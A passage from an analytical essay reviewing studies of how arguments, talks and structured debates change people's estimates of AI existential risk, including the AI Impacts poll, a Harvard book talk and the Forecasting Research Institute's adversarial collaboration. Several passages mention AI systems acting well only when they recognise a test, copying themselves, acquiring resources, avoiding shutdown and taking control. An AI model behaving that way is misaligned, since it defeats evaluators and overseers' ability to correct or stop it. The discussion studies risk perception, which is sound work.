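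Having the code is not enough by itself, either. In *The practical value of flawed models*, a reader describes looking through the simulation before titotal's critique appeared. The superexponential curve seemed suspicious, so the reader set its probability to about zero, but still missed how strange the curve was, along with several other problems. *AI 2027* said that hundreds of people had reviewed its text, though some had seen only parts of it. A non-expert might have taken that number as a sign that someone had checked the model, but as far as the published record shows, nobody had checked it properly.

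But she could have found some of the problems herself. She could have put the doubling times in a spreadsheet, each 10% shorter than the last, and seen that their sum never passes 45 months. She could have asked why the figure was 10%, and noticed that the caption of a graph on the *AI 2027* website gave 15%. She could have compared that graph with METR's and found that its last point was at 30 minutes when it should have been at 15, and that the two earliest models were missing. These checks would not have shown her when a superhuman coder will arrive, but they would have given her a good reason to trust the graph less.

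She could not have found the unused RE-Bench calculation or the bug without reading code. An interactive version might not have helped, because she could change only the numbers its designers let her change, and a result that stays the same may mislead her. If she had moved the starting horizon from 15 minutes to five and seen little difference, she might have concluded that the forecast was robust, when the shape of the curve was the reason the starting point hardly mattered. The forecasters made a similar mistake with RE-Bench. They tried several values for the highest score AI could reach and reported that these made little difference, but every value was well above the best human score. With a limit just below that score, AI would never have reached the human level.

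## What one argument or one talk does to people's beliefs

Far more people will read a short argument about AI risk or go to a talk than will ever audit a forecasting model. Researchers have asked people to estimate the risk before and after an argument or a talk, and the estimates usually rise a little. It is harder to say whether they should have risen, because almost none of these studies included a bad argument that people should have resisted. One poll did include a bad argument, but its topic was music rather than AI.

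### Ten arguments and a decoy

Grace and Young (2024), in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, reduce each argument to a few short premises and list one or more counterarguments below it. Their "second species" argument is that humans dominate other animals because of our superior abilities, and that AI will in effect be a species with abilities superior to ours, so it will dominate us. One counterargument is that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but have not obviously dominated them. The "large impacts" argument has only two premises, that AI will have very large effects on society and that large effects generally raise the chance of large risks. A counterargument is that electricity production also has large effects, but nobody considers it an existential risk.

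Katja Grace and Nathan Young then showed the arguments to about 570 Americans in four rounds, with 500 people in the main one. Grace describes the results in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. Each respondent went through the same steps:

1. They gave the probability that very advanced AI, if humanity develops it, would cause humanity to "go extinct or be substantially disempowered".
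2. They read one of eleven arguments.
3. They said whether they understood it and what they thought of it.
4. They rated how compelling it was, from 1 to 5.
5. They gave the probability again and added any further thoughts.

The eleventh argument was the control. Grace and Young introduced it in the same words as the others, as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity, but it claimed only that AI might contribute substantially to music production.

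In the main round, 65% of respondents gave the same probability both times, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. The ten real arguments raised the average estimate by about 1.3 percentage points. If 100 people raised their estimate and 75 lowered it, as the rounded figures imply, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 7% of the time.

Respondents found none of the eleven arguments very convincing, and each got an average rating between 2 and 3. The music argument had the third-highest rating. Grace calls this "a bit of a blow" to the idea that arguments are more compelling than random noise and that the public can tell.

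However, the rating may be a poor test of that idea. People asked how compelling an argument is may simply say how far they believe it, and it is easy to believe that AI will make a lot of music. They might never ask whether this is a reason to fear extinction. The probabilities are a little more encouraging, because only two arguments did worse than the music one at raising them. Grace and Young thought several of the others that did poorly were weak, including the one about large impacts.

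But the ranking is very uncertain, including at the top. Each argument went to roughly 45 people, of whom about nine would have moved up and seven down, so a few different answers could have changed the order. The highest-ranked arguments were about people using AI to impose futures that others would hate, AI speeding up the invention of dangerous technology, and events moving too fast for anyone to control. The arguments in which AI systems themselves take over, which are closest to the standard case for worry, came next.

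### Counterarguments, sliders and a suggested number

The first round's results confused Grace and Young. Of 40 respondents, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 left them unchanged. Many of those who lowered theirs said they had found the argument fairly compelling. That round included counterarguments below each argument. Grace and Young left the counterarguments out of the second and fourth rounds, and estimates rose overall.

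A split of 21 to 7 would occur by chance only about 1% of the time, so the statistical evidence for the fall in the first round is stronger than for the rise in the main one. It is less certain that the counterarguments caused the fall, because Grace and Young compared separate rounds and did not randomly assign people within a round to see counterarguments or not.

One reader of the AI Impacts post called the reversal embarrassing for humanity and suggested adding a reply to each counterargument. Trötzmüller and Gates's interactive guide already does this, so its readers see the case for worry last, whereas the first round of the poll ended with the critics' arguments. If people mostly follow the last argument they read, the guide will leave them more worried than the poll will. But lowering an estimate after reading a counterargument can also be sensible. A person who starts at 25% may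 find the case weaker than they had assumed after reading about two gaps in it.

People's answers also depended on whether they typed a number, moved a slider or chose a button showing a range. Slider users changed their answers much more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same point twice without remembering the number. Some of the movement in the poll therefore had nothing to do with arguments. People who saw buttons gave lower probabilities from the start, and Young thinks the buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable.

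Across all formats, the mean estimate was 24% and the median 11%. To calculate averages, Grace and Young treated each button as roughly the geometric mean of its range, so the 5–25% button counted as about 11% (the square root of 5 × 25). The median may therefore partly reflect how they converted one popular button into a number.

The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising estimates, which surprised Grace because people often use it in public. The version in the poll said that experts put "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" on human extinction. A commenter suggested that respondents first overstated their own probability and then moved towards the 5%, an effect psychologists call anchoring. The move may also have been reasonable, since someone who says 24%, trusts experts and then learns that they say 5% should lower her estimate. She can do so while finding the argument compelling,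 but a ranking based on how much arguments raise estimates would treat her response as a failure of the argument.

At least one odd answer has no such explanation, from a respondent who rated an argument 4 out of 5 but cut their estimate from 26% to zero. Grace calls the project a "small and scrappy poll", without careful analysis or error checking, and invites others to examine the data. The poll's most useful contribution is the control argument, which anyone could reuse in a larger study.

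### An older experiment with a placebo essay

Eight years earlier, the blogger Scott Alexander had tried a different control, described in Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (2016). He assigned readers to one of five essays by the last digit of their birth date. Four argued that AI was dangerous, and the fifth, the placebo, was about whether we live in a simulation. Alexander had only half the readers rate their concern beforehand, because he worried that people who had just given a number would feel they ought to raise it, but rating beforehand made no difference.

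Average concern rose by half a point on a ten-point scale. Readers of each of the four AI essays were reliably more concerned than readers of the placebo, and about two thirds of the effect remained a month later. The study gives better evidence than the AI Impacts poll did that arguments about AI can change people's minds, because more than 3,600 people took part and the comparison group also read something.

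A commenter noticed a weakness in the placebo. Readers could tell that an essay on simulations was not meant to make them worry about AI, so those who got a real argument may have reported more worry just to be polite. The music argument handles this problem better because it was also presented as being about a threat. Alexander's readers had chosen to read his blog, which probably made them more polite than most. About 1,280 of them did not return for the second survey, so the two-thirds figure may leave out people who disliked the subject.

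The experiment also provides weak evidence about whether readers can tell better arguments from worse ones. Several commenters thought one of the four AI essays was much worse than the others, and complained that it was wordy or relied too heavily on the worries of famous people. But right after reading, its effect on beliefs was not reliably different from the effects of the other three. A month later, its readers had lost more of the gain, which Alexander attributed to noise. Either the commenters were unusual, or readers can dislike how an essay argues and still end up about as worried as people who read a better one.

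### A book talk at Harvard

A talk gives people more time with the argument than a paragraph on a screen does. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections he had collected from colleagues and people in AI safety. One was that language models might be easier to align than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

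*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports Kestin and Soares's surveys of the audience. About 180 people attended, and the two surveys could be matched for 89 of them. Respondents answered the question about extinction or disempowerment from AI Impacts' survey of researchers by choosing one of seven probability ranges, assuming that companies developed AI largely unimpeded. They also rated their confidence in that answer from 1 (a pure guess) to 5 (a firm, unchangeable view).

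| How much they had heard about the risk before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |
| Everyone | 89 | 33% | 7% | +6 |

The last row includes one person who had heard nothing. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this only means that the middle person was now in the next range up. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and most people did not change their answer. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have been better able to engage with the objections, but only two experts changed their answers, so there is very little change to explain.

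The audience was also unusual. They had chosen to attend an evening event about a book with an alarming title, and 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Of the people who took the first survey, 40 either skipped the second or couldn't be matched to it, and some of them may have found the talk unconvincing and left. The organisers asked how much people had known beforehand only at the end of the evening, when those impressed by the talk might have decided that they had known very little.

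Soares and the man who had interviewed him on stage were testing the effect of Soares's own talk about his book. The surveys were anonymous and the numbers are simple, so there is no particular reason to distrust them. But people with a stake in a result are more likely to interpret it favourably, so the paper's interpretation of confidence deserves a closer look.

### Does growing confidence mean that people learned something?

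Average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02, and by 0.80 among people who had heard only a little about the risk. People whose estimates rose also tended to become more confident. Kestin and Soares see this as a sign of greater clarity, "consistent with belief updating". But newcomers may instead have become surer because they heard one case much more fully than any other and did not know what was missing.

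Becoming more confident is a poor sign that someone has updated their beliefs. Suppose someone is very confident that the risk is under 5%. She hears a serious new argument, moves to 30% and now feels that she is guessing. She has responded well to the argument, but she would weaken the correlation that the paper relies on. That correlation is also weak, at 0.29, and people whose estimates stayed the same became more confident too.

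An experiment on a very different question shows that one-sided information can make people more confident. In *The illusion of information adequacy*, Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) asked 1,261 Americans whether a school that was running out of water should merge with another school. Everyone read one neutral fact. Some also read three arguments for merging and three against, while others read only the arguments for one side.

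People who had read only one side were as likely to think they had adequate information as people who had read both. Those who had read one side were also more confident in their recommendation, at 71 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 65. Half of the people who had read only one side then read the other. Most kept their recommendation, but their average confidence fell from 71 to 67.

These participants could not have known much about an invented school, so they resemble the newcomers at Harvard more than the experts. But Gehlbach and colleagues had not planned the confidence comparisons as main tests, and the differences were small. They also did not measure how confident people were before reading anything. Newcomers might leave even a balanced discussion surer than they arrived, because they were no longer guessing.

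The Harvard audience heard a moderator raise objections for half an hour, which is much better than hearing none. But Soares answered them, and nobody on stage had the job of defending the objections. A newcomer, like a reader of the interactive guide, might reasonably have concluded that each objection had a good reply.

One detail in the Harvard data fits the less flattering explanation a little better. Before the event, newcomers and people who had heard a great deal about the risk gave similar estimates. Afterwards, the newcomers' estimates were higher. If the evening had taught newcomers a short version of what the others had learned over time, their estimates should have stayed close to the others'. It looks more as though hearing the full argument for the first time raises people's estimates and later reading lowers some of them again. But the groups may have differed in other ways,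 and a follow-up survey a month later would have been a better test.

### Conversions and debate votes

The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise public awareness of AI risk, has measured changes in belief without asking for probabilities. People list three events, in order of likelihood, that could cause human extinction within 100 years. They then read an article or watch a video about AI risk and make the list again. The group has called the share of people who add AI or move it up the list the "conversion rate".

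In April 2023 the group tested seven media items, each on 50 Americans. The rate ranged from around 30% for two items from Fox News to 52% for one from *The Economist*. Respondents trusted Fox less than the other outlets, which might explain the gap, but the items also differed in content, length and speaker.

Someone who has just watched a video about AI will remember AI when she makes her second list. Even a video arguing that AI is harmless might produce some conversions, because it would also bring AI to mind. The rate counts only upward moves, so random changes can only raise it. If Grace and Young had counted this way, they could have reported that 20% of their respondents were converted without mentioning the 15% who moved the other way. The Observatory also asked for probabilities, which rose by between 4 and 11 points on average, but no group saw an unrelated item for comparison.

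The question about three events is more useful when respondents have not just watched something, because it then shows how many people think of AI unprompted. Otto reports in *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* that this share rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the latest survey. Otto calls the method rough and says some participants plainly did not take the questions seriously.

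Debate organisers use an even simpler measure, which is support for the motion before and after the debate. On 22 June 2023, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued in a Munk Debate, part of a Canadian series, that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yann LeCun and another AI researcher, Melanie Mitchell, argued that it doesn't. The organisers counted 67% in favour beforehand and 64% afterwards. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) reports this as a three-point swing against the motion and names LeCun and Mitchell as the winners.

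The vote at the debate measured only the net change in opinion, so it cannot support the announcement by Munk Debates (2023), six days later, that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions. If 20% of the audience had switched from yes to no and 17% from no to yes, the result would have been the same, but 37% would have changed their minds. Even the net change may not be real. According to von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, the voting system broke down at the end, and the organisers collected the final votes by email from an unknown number of people.

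Von Wendt, who openly sided with Bengio and Tegmark, followed the debate closely and made a table of each speaker's claims. He listed Bengio's probability of an existential catastrophe as 10% to 50%. Someone, evidently Bengio, commented that the figure was actually for superhuman AI and came from a show of hands at a workshop. If an attentive viewer with years of interest in the subject could confuse the two, many people in the audience probably did too. A comprehension test would have caught this mistake, unlike a vote on the motion.

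### Control conditions that would measure discrimination

All these studies can show whether people's answers changed. The ones with a control can also suggest how much of the change came from the content of an argument. To measure discrimination, researchers would have to show people sound and flawed arguments on both sides, and assign them at random:

| Group | What people read | Example |
|---|---|---|
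| A | Nothing; they just answer twice | – |
| B | A true but irrelevant claim, introduced as a reason to worry | AI will contribute a lot to music |
| C | A sound argument for more worry | A system might behave well only when it recognises a test, so passing tests is weaker evidence of safety than it looks |
| D | A flawed argument for more worry | Nobody fully understands how language models work, so they will probably kill everyone |
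| E | A sound argument for less worry | Companies lose money when their systems ignore instructions, so they have a reason to fix the faults they notice |
| F | A flawed argument for less worry | People have feared new technologies before and survived, so AI cannot be an existential risk |

Group A would show how much answers change on their own, and group B would show how much people change their answers to please whoever is asking. The differences between C and D and between E and F would measure discrimination. Researchers need both pairs because someone inclined to worry might accept both C and D and reject both E and F.

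Researchers can run this test without knowing whether AI will cause a catastrophe, because an argument can be flawed whether or not its conclusion is true. They could ask people who disagree about the risk to review the arguments, and keep only the arguments that both sides classify the same way. They should also stop asking how compelling an argument is, and instead ask whether its claim is true and whether the claim, if true, makes the conclusion more likely. A respondent could then agree that AI will transform music but say that this has nothing to do with extinction.

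The same design could test a tool. In an invented example, people who have not used an explainer raise their estimates by 8 points after a sound argument for worry and by 6 after a flawed one. People who have used it raise theirs by 7 points after the sound argument and by 1 after the flawed one. The explainer has tripled the gap between their responses to sound and flawed arguments, from 2 points to 6, but a study that measured only belief shift would show just that it had made people harder to persuade.

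Such a study needs more people than AI Impacts had. To reliably distinguish an argument that moves 20% of readers upwards from one that moves 10%, researchers need about 200 readers per group, or about 1,200 for all six groups, which online panels can supply.

An event like the one at Harvard cannot easily split its audience into six groups, but small changes would help. If the audience also answered after the 13-minute talk, before Kestin raised any objections, the organisers could see whether confidence rose during the talk and fell during the conversation, as one would expect from the school experiment. At a later event, they could add a second speaker who believes the objections and toss a coin to decide who goes last. They could also ask everyone to state the best objection they had heard and the reply to it, and have someone who was not on stage mark the answers.

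## Eight weeks of structured disagreement about AI risk

The Harvard audience spent about an hour on the case for worry, and people in the online polls spent a few minutes. Anyone who stays sceptical after so little time may just need to hear more. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tested this by giving 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI risk eight weeks to study and debate it. Eleven of them thought the risk was tiny, and nine of those sceptics were superforecasters, generalists with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. They were not experts on alignment, but they were unusually careful. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project. By the end the sceptics could explain the case for worry quite well but had hardly changed their minds.

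The fullest account is *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, March 2024). A journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg and Karger, 2025), appeared in *Risk Analysis*.

The study followed the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. Participants had an incentive to share persuasive arguments, but neither group moved the other much. Some readers blamed the format. Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments before, and that a couple of months of discussion alongside a dozen other questions might not be enough even for a smart person. Others complained that few of the experts knew the subject well enough to make the case.

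### Who took part and what they did

The study was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents have to describe each other's views fairly and say in advance what evidence would change their own. The institute picked eleven sceptics who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had explained their forecasts well. Two were experts in relevant fields. It then looked for eleven people likely to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended some of them, and the rest came from a wider search among AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI. Several in this concerned group also had strong forecasting records.

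The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute defined this as human extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

Participants debated on a private forum, where moderators started threads on the main disagreements and stepped in when people became combative. Every two weeks, each person had a video call with someone from the other group. They had to summarise each other's views and then look for questions that might change their minds. The sceptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky and other material that Open Philanthropy staff recommended, and most of them attended three question sessions with specialists. The concerned group had less to read and spent a median of 31 hours on the project. So the design gave the sceptics more opportunity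 to be persuaded than it gave the concerned group.

### Could each side explain the other?

At the end, participants wrote down the three best arguments on each side, and Rosenberg and colleagues compared the lists. The sceptics argued, among other things, that many things would have to go wrong in a short time, that killing everyone is very hard, and that theoretical arguments deserve little weight without real examples. The concerned group listed all of these when summarising the sceptics' views. The sceptics correctly reported that the concerned group thought alignment was technically hard, progress was fast and companies had incentives to be careless.

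The sceptics' summary matched the concerned group's own arguments less well. In a comment on the institute's summary, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Forecasting Research Institute, Jhrosenberg and colleagues, 2024), participant Alex Lawsen pointed out that the sceptics had left out the first claim on the concerned group's list, that many things must go right for humanity to survive. The sceptics also attributed to the concerned group an argument it rarely used, that people should be very cautious about extreme dangers even when they are unlikely. These mistakes suggest that some sceptics understood the argument as "this might happen, so take care" when the other side meant "this will probably happen unless we stop it".

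The check was also limited because the research team judged the summaries and never asked participants whether the other group had understood them. Three of the eleven concerned participants volunteered that they were dissatisfied with the sceptics' understanding, and one sceptic said the same of the concerned group. The report's summary cites "moderate evidence" against misunderstanding as the explanation for the disagreement, which fits the data better than the "strong evidence" cited in its conclusion.

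### How little the estimates moved

| Probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 | Sceptics, start | Sceptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but their reasons give little sign that the sceptics had persuaded them. Three of the six said that governments and the public had started to take AI risk more seriously, or that regulation now looked more likely. GPT-4 had just come out, and the study coincided with a burst of public attention. The person with the highest estimate went from 65% to 55%, partly because of the forum discussions, but was hardly reassured, having only moved some probability to futures in which AI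 takes over and people survive for a while.

Among the sceptics, five raised their risk estimates, four lowered theirs and one corrected a typing error. A few of these changes reflected deference to other people more than arguments about AI, even though the project was designed around argument and the participants were used to making up their own minds. One sceptic, citing the wisdom of crowds, doubled a tiny estimate because most other people's were higher. Another raised theirs partly after learning that somebody else was more worried than expected.

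### What a crux is worth

Participants and moderators came up with about 250 candidate cruxes. The institute turned the most promising into precise questions, nearly all with answers due by 2030. Participants spent ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four others. For each question, they estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers then calculated the probability of catastrophe that each participant's estimates implied if the event did not happen.

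Rosenberg and colleagues wanted cruxes, or questions that would change people's views most *in expectation*, which means weighting the size of each change by its probability. An alien landing might transform someone's view of AI risk, but the question of whether aliens will land by 2030 is worth very little to someone who is nearly sure they won't.

In their example, a person starts at 25%. She gives some event a 20% chance of happening, and she would put the risk at 6.2% if it happened and at 29.7% if it didn't. These figures have to average back to her starting point, and they do:

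0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% = 1.24% + 23.76% = 25%

If they had averaged 35%, she would already expect to become more worried and should raise her estimate now. One sceptic found this mistake in their own forecast during the study. The sceptic saw about a 50% chance of changing the estimate within seven years, and thought any change would almost certainly be upwards. The sceptic then realised the current figure must be too low and multiplied it by ten.

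The example closely resembles a real question about whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say by 2030 that their own estimates of the risk had halved. Neel Nanda, Rohin Shah and Nate Soares are among the five. The median concerned participant gave this outcome a 20% chance and would put the risk at 6% if it happened.

To measure how much such a question is worth, the institute used a scoring rule for forecasts. A forecaster's *log score* is the logarithm of the probability she gave to what actually happened, so giving the true outcome a higher probability earns a better score. The *value of information* of a crux is how much she expects her score on the main question to improve once she knows how the crux turned out. With C for the crux and U for the catastrophe, the calculation is:

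Value = P(C) × D(P(U if C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U if not C), P(U))

Here D(q, p) = q × log(q ÷ p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q) ÷ (1 − p)), which is the expected gain in score from replacing an old probability p with a better-informed one, q. The sum is easier to follow with all four possible futures written out, using logarithms to base 10:

| Future | Chance of this future | Her first probability for the outcome | Her probability once she knows about the crux | Change in log score |
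|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crux happens, catastrophe | 1.24% | 25% | 6.2% | −0.606 |
| Crux happens, no catastrophe | 18.76% | 75% | 93.8% | +0.097 |
| No crux, catastrophe | 23.76% | 25% | 29.7% | +0.075 |
| No crux, no catastrophe | 56.24% | 75% | 70.3% | −0.028 |

Multiplying each change by the chance of that future and adding the results gives about 0.0127. The most she could gain from any question is about 0.244, the value of learning for certain whether the catastrophe was coming, so this crux is worth roughly 5% of the maximum.

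That is typical of the best questions in the study. Each person's most valuable question was worth a median of 5.3% of a perfect answer in the concerned group and 9.5% among the sceptics. These percentages depend partly on the choice of scale. In the example, the person expects the crux to move her estimate by an average of 7.5 percentage points, which is a fifth of the 37.5 points she would expect if she learned the answer for certain. The institute preferred a logarithmic scale because many sceptics gave tiny probabilities, and a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%.

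Many questions had no value, because neither answer would change a participant's estimate of the risk. Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab*, which contains the study's data and code, gives the example of a participant who put the risk at 3% and the chance of a wave of serious AI-assisted cyberattacks at 15%, and who would stay at 3% whether or not the attacks happened. Six questions had no value to the median person in either group, including whether the American economy would grow by an average of 4% a year to 2030 and whether the government would require tests before companies release AI systems. People had only ten minutes for each of these, and better wording might have made some of them useful. A reader who follows AI news to find out whether the technology is dangerous could ask whether either outcome of a given story would change her estimate.

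### The best shared crux

A question can be informative to one side and irrelevant to the other. The concerned group's most valuable questions by 2030 were mostly about alignment research and dangerous abilities, while the sceptics cared more about new lethal technologies and real cases of AI seeking power. The question that would do most to bring the two sides together asked whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can do three things:

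- make effective plans for copying themselves without human help;
- acquire resources effectively;
- avoid being shut down outside a controlled environment.

The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%. The question was the best shared crux for 49 of the 121 pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant, counting its short and long versions together. No other question was the best crux for more than seven pairs.

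Even this question would not close much of the gap. The institute illustrated the median result with a sceptic, given the alias Blake, who began at 0.2%, and a concerned participant, called Yael, who began at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. If METR finds the three abilities, Yael rises to 30.5% and Blake to 0.22%, and the gap grows to about 30 points. If it doesn't, Yael drops to 19.4% and the gap shrinks to about 19. Their combined estimate of the chance that METR finds the abilities is 22%, which gives an expected gap between 21 and 22 points. Rosenberg and colleagues, who measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale, put the reduction at 5.35%.

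The two would therefore agree more mainly because nothing alarming had happened and Yael had become a little less worried. Yael herself cannot expect the gap to narrow, for the same arithmetical reason that the earlier figures averaged back to 25%. She gives the event a 31.5% chance, which leaves the expected gap at 22.7 points. Blake gives it 15% and expects the gap to fall to about 21. The expected narrowing comes entirely from Blake's belief that Yael overestimates the chance of the event. A shared crux works like a bet in that the gap will shrink substantially only if the person who expects bad news by 2030 turns out to be wrong.

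The answers to other questions would push the groups further apart. If the five alignment researchers halved their risk estimates, the concerned group would also become much less worried, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered that question would not change their views at all. The researchers will most likely not halve their estimates, in which case many concerned participants would become slightly more worried and most sceptics would not change their views.

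### Closer over a thousand years

One participant suggested asking about a wider range of bad outcomes over a longer period. The institute asked for estimates of the chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the world's population or reduce human well-being to below 4 out of 10.

| When one of these happens | Concerned (median) | Sceptics (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
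| Between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

Each figure is a separate median, so the columns do not add up to exactly 100%. Over the whole period, the concerned group put the risk at 40% and the sceptics at 30%. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement is about timing. Both groups put the chance at around 90% that by 2100 AI would surpass people at the thinking involved in nearly all economically important work. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The sceptics thought some important tasks would still need people, robots would improve slowly, and society might choose not to deploy the most powerful systems.

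But the table differs in both the outcomes it covers and the time horizon. For existential catastrophe before 2100, the concerned group's final estimate was more than 150 times the sceptics'. For the wider set of outcomes over the same period, it was less than five times as high, so much of the apparent agreement comes from including outcomes short of extinction. Among these, the sceptics gave the highest probability, 4%, to people using AI to make life miserable for most of humanity, for example through a global surveillance state. Nobody has a track record of forecasting the year 3000, and most evidence about forecasting skill comes from questions about world politics that were settled within two years.

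The sceptics also took the risk more seriously than their label suggests. Several said they considered even a 1% risk high. One thought that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance. A voter who wants to know whether governments should act might learn more from that remark than from the difference between 0.12% and 20%.

### Why they did not converge

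The sceptics started from the assumption that big changes usually take a long time and that people respond to danger, while the concerned participants started from what has often happened to other species when a more intelligent one arrived. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would wipe out humanity or that people would survive alongside something much cleverer than themselves. Eight weeks of discussion gave them many arguments but very little new evidence about how advanced AI behaves. The sceptics said they would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour, so in their view there was not much to respond to yet.

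They also disagreed about how far to trust a long chain of reasoning. The sceptics tended to list everything that had to go wrong for a catastrophe to happen and multiply the probabilities, as a reader might with Carlsmith's premises, while the concerned group listed everything that had to go right to avoid one. In the comments on the summary by the Forecasting Research Institute and colleagues, the superforecaster David Mathers argued that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong. If such an argument doesn't persuade a group of careful people with good forecasting records, he thought, that is a strong sign that it isn't good enough. He also suspected that AI safety researchers have a personal reason to believe the argument for AI risk, since it would make them some of the most important people in history.

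Ted Sanders, one of the two experts among the sceptics, offered a more charitable explanation. Nothing like advanced AI has existed before, so anyone who predicts catastrophe has to explain, in several steps, why the future will differ from the past. The sceptics only have to point out that such a catastrophe has never happened. On this account, the concerned group's arguments are long because of the position it is defending, not necessarily because it has a general taste for theory. Mathers agreed that this was probably the explanation but did not think it helped, because having good reasons for an argument's length does not make the argument more reliable.

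Lawsen objected to treating the sceptics as neutral judges. The institute had chosen them because they were sceptical, and they had already remained unpersuaded after an earlier tournament. If, say, people chosen this way would stay unmoved 95% of the time when the argument for worry was bad and 90% of the time when it was good, then by Goldman's ratio their staying unmoved is almost no evidence against it. Sanders replied that the result is still some evidence, because the sceptics could have found holes in their early thinking and raised their estimates by a few points. Mathers added that the superforecasters in the original tournament had not been chosen for scepticism, and they had hardly moved either. Lawsen's objection seems right about the eight-week study alone, and Mathers's reply restores some of the lost evidence. Both points also apply to the concerned group. The sceptics' arguments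 failed to persuade most of its members, whom the institute had chosen because it expected them to be worried.

Social influence may also have played a part. Apart from the question about economic growth by 2070, each group's most valuable question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics would learn most from superforecasters becoming more worried, and the concerned group from alignment researchers becoming less worried. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that people expect those they trust to change their minds only in response to good new evidence. But people who simply wanted to agree with their friends would give the same answers, so the study cannot rule that out.

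Finally, the institute may have asked the wrong questions. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, said its definition of existential catastrophe covered only about a quarter of the AI takeovers he expects. In many of these takeovers, the economy grows quickly and millions of people survive, but AI systems permanently control nearly everything. Josh Rosenberg, who led the study, replied that his team had struggled to write a testable definition of takeover, and that a less extreme question had not removed the disagreement. When asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, the concerned group gave a median of 32% and the sceptical group 1%. The groups therefore disagreed about more than whether a few people would survive, but this question still leaves out Greenblatt's scenarios, in which AI takes control without killing most people.

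The answers about cruxes were also unstable. One question asked about two AI disasters by 2030, the second worse than the first. The concerned group's median estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe, given such disasters, was 37% when they spent ten minutes on the question and 17% when they spent an hour. The second figure was below where most of them had started, so the disasters had become a reason for less concern. The concerned participants had also mostly said that new AI policies would not change their estimates much, yet during the study a few of them lowered their estimates substantially because of political attention to AI. People may be bad at predicting what will change their minds, in which case the small values for individual cruxes do not prove that the disagreement will last.

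### What has happened since

Some questions from the 2022 tournament have now been answered. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a follow-up in September 2025 found that both superforecasters and experts had badly underestimated near-term AI progress. Superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to benchmark results that AI systems later achieved. That figure is second-hand and deserves some caution, but at least one well-known result is consistent with the finding. The tournament's superforecasters expected an AI system to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and its experts expected it in 2030. Google DeepMind announced a gold-medal performance in July 2025.

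Faster AI progress weakens one argument made by the sceptics in the later study, that 2100 is too soon for AI to become dangerous enough to kill everyone. It does not contradict their main view, because they already expected very capable AI this century. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how far people should trust a group's estimate for 2100 if that group turns out to be right about 2030.

Most of the cruxes run until 2030, and their exact wording matters. The best shared crux requires METR or a similar group to conclude that AI models can copy themselves, gather resources and avoid shutdown. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 looks relevant, but breaking into another company is not the same as doing those three things. Even if a group did reach that conclusion, people might disagree about what counts as avoiding shutdown, which could mean keeping spare copies running on several cloud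 services or, in a much stronger sense, being able to break into secure data centres and hide there.

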